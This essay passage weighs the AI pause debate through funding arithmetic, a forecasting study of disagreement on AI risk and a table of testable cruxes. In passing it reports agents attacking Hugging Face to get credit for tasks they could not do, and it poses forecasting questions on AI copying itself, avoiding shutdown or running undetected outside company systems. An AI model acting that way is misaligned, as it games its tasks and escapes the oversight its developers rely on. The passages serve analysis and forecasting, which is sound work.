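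Mass resignation is a drastic tactic, but the people who resign bear most of the immediate burden themselves, so the public may resent it much less than a blocked road. In *Against SURA*, Alexander worries that careful companies would lose their safety staff, a danger that surveys of public sympathy can't measure.

### Do the two approaches compete?

The two approaches compete most directly for people, because nobody can run a safety team at Anthropic and a campaign against Anthropic at once, though a person can do one after the other. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, and his knowledge of how such companies work makes the AI Futures Project's forecasts more credible. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from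 them. He could warn the public only because he had been an insider, and OpenAI's public embarrassment then made it easier for other insiders to speak.

They also compete for money. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* uses "Plan 1" for an international effort to stop the race, and "Plan 2" for trying to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The essay claims that Plan 2 gets far more funding, so extra money would do more good in Plan 1 even in the eyes of someone who thinks Plan 2 is more likely to work. A simple rule shows why, if each plan has steadily diminishing returns:

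**Value of the next dollar ∝ promise of the plan ÷ money it already has**

Suppose a donor considers Plan 2 three times as promising as Plan 1, but Plan 2 already has 95% of the money. The next dollar is worth 3 ÷ 95, or about 0.03, in Plan 2 and 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, in Plan 1. The donor should give to Plan 1 until it has a quarter of the total. The 95% is only an example, because the essay doesn't give funding figures. The rule also works only if neither plan damages the other, and Alexander disputes this for some of the tactics that pause advocates use.

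The two approaches help each other most with credibility. Coxon's warning might have faded like Sharma's if Hubinger and Marks had not still been at Anthropic to confirm it, and they might not have spoken so bluntly in public if Coxon had not resigned. Outside pressure can also help safety staff argue for a delay with their managers, since a delay is easier to justify when the alternative might be a hostile law.

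Working inside an AI company helps only if insiders are willing to contradict their employers in public. When a company lobbies for a weak law and its safety team stays silent, the team's reputation helps the lobbyists. Employees who openly support rules that would bind their own company avoid most of that problem, and pause advocates have much less reason to want them to quit.

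## Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Nearly all of these disagreements are at least partly about facts, but evidence could settle few of them within a year. Outside evaluators can already check some of the companies' promises. Someone would have to try a halt to find out whether rivals would follow, or whether progress would catch up afterwards. The probability of catastrophe is the hardest to settle, because the only conclusive test is to build superintelligence and observe whether it causes one.

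To settle a disagreement, evidence also has to change people's minds. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested how easily that happens.

### Two months of organised argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their views. The institute recruited 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The other eleven were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

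The study bears only indirectly on the pause debate. Pause advocates and incrementalists would both have belonged to its concerned group, and its central question was how large the risk is, not what to do about it.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

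| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

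Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, since in a survey at the end each camp could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other camp used. Scientists who try adversarial collaboration often find it hard to say whether it changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

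#### How the researchers scored cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030, and the organisers picked 33 for quick forecasts. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out the risk if the event didn't happen, since the numbers have to satisfy:

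**overall risk = (chance of event × risk if it happens) + (chance of no event × risk if it doesn't)**

Suppose a worried participant puts the overall risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, then its not happening must raise the estimate to 29.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues called the expected change in one person's belief the value of information. In this example, it is roughly 5% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half the participants in each camp had a crux that was about this informative or more so.

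A second score, the value of discrimination, measured how much an answer was expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

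The formula also shows why people with extreme estimates are so hard to persuade. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would already put their estimate above 0.1%. Likewise, someone at 95%, close to Yudkowsky's position, can expect at most a 10% chance of ever coming down to 50%. So a person can be open to evidence and still correctly predict that they probably won't change their mind.

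#### Which events would have moved each camp?

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Both groups would also have learned a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

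Most of the study's questions don't close until 2030, so it has no final score yet. Events in 2026 bear on some of those questions. A sceptic who wanted to see harmful behaviour outside the laboratory can now study the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. The attack isn't a clear case of AI seeking power, because the agents were mainly trying to get credit for tasks they couldn't do.

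Whether any AI has met the METR question's standard depends on how strictly one reads it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one criterion was much harder than the rest for frontier models, which run on specialised servers, and would take a team of human engineers to meet. An AI could therefore do several alarming things without settling the question.

One political forecast looks half right so far. A concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from 21% to 18%, partly because they thought it likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced it. The European Union now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

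#### Where the two camps really differed

Both the sceptics and the concerned group saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The concerned group saw a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

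The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No event before 2030 is likely to refute either assumption.

Evidence may not have to settle the probability of catastrophe for people to agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Someone with that view could support strict regulation without changing their estimate of the risk. In the pause debate, however, two people who both put the risk at 25% can still disagree about campaigning for a halt.

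### Did being wrong about AI progress change anyone's view of risk?

All eleven sceptics had taken part in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports that it had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers rewarded people for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%.

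Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results AI achieved.

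That weakens one popular argument for the sceptics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum post argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough. But superforecasters earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and they did poorly on AI questions. They may still be right about extinction, since how soon a model can solve olympiad problems is weak evidence of how hard it would be to cause human extinction.

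The follow-up scored old forecasts, so it can't show whether the forecasters have since changed their minds about risk. They should have, to the extent that their doubts depended on timing. Some sceptics in the 2023 study argued that 2100 was too early for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that argument now looks much weaker. Others argued that AI might not want to harm people, or that society would respond in time, and faster progress in mathematics hardly affects either claim.

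The few people known to have reacted to faster progress didn't all react the same way. Several concerned participants became slightly less worried after GPT-4 because it got governments' attention, whereas the acceleration of 2026 made Amodei want to slow down.

Vitalik Buterin suggests that the policies people want depend heavily on how much progress they expect. Someone who expects AI to be roughly as important as the industrial revolution will want everyone to share in it, and will worry about a few people in one country controlling access. But someone who thinks superintelligence could destroy the world within three years will wonder why anybody is building it at all. The two might have the same values and still want opposite policies, so evidence about timelines could bring them together.

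### How two debaters converged

The LessWrong writers Seth Herd and cousin_it moved much closer to agreement than the institute's two camps did. On 28 November 2026, they published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), a debate about where people who want to reduce AI risk should put their money and effort. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to publish. They report that each persuaded the other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot", which had not happened in their previous debate.

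The fullest summary of their final statements is Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), from a humour site written by an AI model, so its details deserve some caution. By its account, cousin_it would shift some money towards activism to slow AI, which cousin_it thinks is undervalued because AI companies move faster than society. On this view, activists don't need to work on alignment themselves, just as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader made cars safer without working on car technology.

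Herd thinks broad arguments can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the project. Herd's side of the debate includes simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Herd also thinks that ideally fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit loudly, because if everyone who was worried left, only the optimists would remain. More of the people who make models more capable would ideally do the same.

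The debaters also considered whether some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers quickly fix every visible fault, people see fewer warning signs and become less careful. But deliberately leaving the faults in place and fixing them at the last minute was compared in the debate to playing chicken with the headlights off.

Herd and cousin_it published only their final statements, not their drafts, so there is no public record of which argument changed whose mind at each step. It probably helped that they were deciding how to divide effort, since someone who wants a bit more money for activism can easily agree with someone who wants to judge each project separately. Pause advocates and incrementalists usually argue about which whole strategy is right, which makes agreement harder. Both debaters also took the danger seriously from the start, unlike the institute's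 sceptics. One friendly pair is weak evidence, but the method is very easy to copy.

A good reason to try it is Herd's earlier warning, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, that when people worried about AI tell the public different things, much of their effort cancels out.

Herd's top priority for research is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. At present, people mostly guess.

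### Which cruxes could anyone test, and when?

Carlsmith distinguishes three things that make AI development safer: learning to build more capable systems safely, being able to tell how dangerous a system is, and being able to hold back when necessary. Most of the disagreements are about building safely or holding back. But testing them often depends on being able to tell how dangerous a system is, because people learn little from an experiment on a dangerous model if they can't recognise the danger.

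In the table, "within a year" means that useful evidence could arrive by the end of 2027. "Only by trying" means that someone would have to attempt at least a brief halt. "Too late" means that conclusive evidence might arrive only with the catastrophe.

| Crux | Facts or values, and when testable | What would favour a halt | What would favour incremental steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | Facts. Partial evidence within a year, conclusive evidence too late | Safety methods that work on today's models fail on the next generation | The same methods keep working, about as well as their developers predicted |
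| How much safety would extra time buy? | Facts. Partly within a year | AI remains poor at judging safety research, so the work needs many years of human effort | AI matches experts at judging it, so a year or two might be enough |
| How soon will dangerous systems arrive? | Facts. The trend within a year, the exact danger level perhaps too late | AI builds a better successor with no human help | Progress slows even though companies keep adding chips |
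| Would progress catch up after a pause? | Facts. Only by trying | Progress resumes at about its old rate | Capabilities jump back to the old trend within months |
| Could governments agree to a halt and enforce it? | Facts. Only by trying, though trial inspections could happen within a year | China accepts a serious offer, and inspectors find chips hidden as a test | China refuses such an offer, or inspectors miss the chips |
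| Would a halt last too long or give governments too much power? | Facts and values. Only by trying | Governments lift a temporary limit as soon as developers meet its conditions | Governments keep the limit anyway, or start inspecting small computers |
| Should one company or country stop alone? | Facts. Only by trying, but a short stop would help | Rivals also give up some speed | Rivals use the time to pull ahead |
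| Are the companies trustworthy? | Facts. Within a year | Evaluators find concealed incidents or broken promises | A company stops profitable work because its own tests found a danger |
| Is more gained inside the companies or outside? | Mostly facts. Partly within a year | Companies slow down only when laws or public anger force them to | Safety staff win costly delays that no law required |

The disagreement in the first row matters most and is the hardest to test fairly. Researchers could take safety methods developed on the models of 2026, predict how often they would fail on the models of 2027, and check the results. If the methods kept working as predicted, that would be evidence for the incrementalists. It would not satisfy Bensinger and colleagues, who expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, because every model in the experiment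 would still be too weak to kill everyone. Failure would be more decisive, since methods that stop working from one generation to the next are unlikely to work after a jump to superintelligence.

A brief pause would provide evidence on several of these disagreements. If American companies stopped frontier training and capabilities research for a month, they would learn whether Chinese companies slowed down too, how fast progress recovered, and how well outsiders could verify that everyone had stopped. An incrementalist could support this experiment without favoring a long pause, provided that the American lead over China is several months, as most estimates suggest.

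A one-month halt would be a limited experiment. A rival would lose little by joining, so one that did might still refuse to stop for a year. The experiment would also provide almost no evidence about whether a long halt would end on time or whether investors would return afterward. If it went badly, opponents of a halt would cite it for years.

No experiment can settle questions of value, such as how much future generations matter compared with people alive today or how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for the benefits of AI. But if the next generation of models turned out plainly uncontrollable, even someone who cared only about people alive now would want a halt, and the dispute over values would be about how long the halt should last.

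### How can one incident strengthen both camps?

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded many people in both camps that they had been right, and each camp describes it accurately. Pause advocates see agents that knowingly did wrong, at a company that had failed to act on similar behaviour two months earlier. Incrementalists see an attack that did limited damage, after which the company invited outside investigators and the industry tightened its monitoring.

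The institute's researchers ran into this problem when they wrote forecasting questions. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless episode that technically counts, so they would draw different conclusions if the answer were yes.

Both can be reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule tells a person how far to change their mind after an incident:

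**new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the incident if AI is getting out of control ÷ chance of it if the problems are manageable)**

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause advocate sees a 50% chance that AI is getting out of control, and an incrementalist sees a 20% chance. The pause advocate thinks an attack like this is three times as likely if AI is getting out of control, so their estimate rises to 75%. The incrementalist thinks an attack that the company detects, contains and discloses is twice as likely if the problems are manageable, so their odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or about 11%. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the gap between them grows from 30 points to 64 because they disagree about whether such an incident is more likely when AI is getting out of control or when its problems are manageable.

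Warnings from company leaders have a similar effect. Many people find them credible because businesses seldom tell the public that their product might kill everyone. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) concludes instead that people should ignore whatever the companies say about AI risk. On this reading, each new warning makes the companies less believable. rahulxyz argues that their leaders signed a statement about extinction in 2023, then sped up, and released several stronger models soon after endorsing slower progress in September 2026.

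That view does make a rough prediction that warnings won't lead to action that requires sacrifice. Anthropic's decision two months later to delay pretraining counts against it only slightly, because the sacrifice was small.

### How would stating a prediction in advance help?

Someone who makes a prediction has to decide what an incident would mean before they know whether it will suit their side. A useful prediction should include an event that outsiders can recognise, a date, a probability, and what the person would conclude if the event happened and if it didn't.

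Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2027, evaluators will report that an AI agent ran undetected outside a frontier company's systems for at least a week. A pause advocate says 40% and an incrementalist says 5%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better:

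| | Pause advocate (40%) | Incrementalist (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.16 | 0.0025 |

The incrementalist scores much worse if the event happens and somewhat better if it doesn't. One question proves little, because an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens, but twenty questions would begin to show whose picture of AI was more accurate. Even then, a good record on incidents wouldn't prove that someone was right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust a camp's estimate for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove accurate.

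Many of the best-known predictions in this debate are too vague to score. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like this happens by September 2027, he can still say that it could have, and he may be right. A stated probability would at least show how surprised he should be. Decker's claim that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years does have a date, but the clearest refutation would be AI killing everyone before then, which would leave nobody to score the claim.

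Commitments to change sides are rarer and more valuable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince it. Lifland wants a slowdown until researchers have high confidence in alignment, but he doesn't say how much confidence is enough or what would provide it. Each could name a result he doesn't control, such as a finding by embedded evaluators, and say in advance how he would respond to it.

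They would also have to name the measure, because frontier models' progress in Sherburn's experiment had sped up on one measure but not on another.
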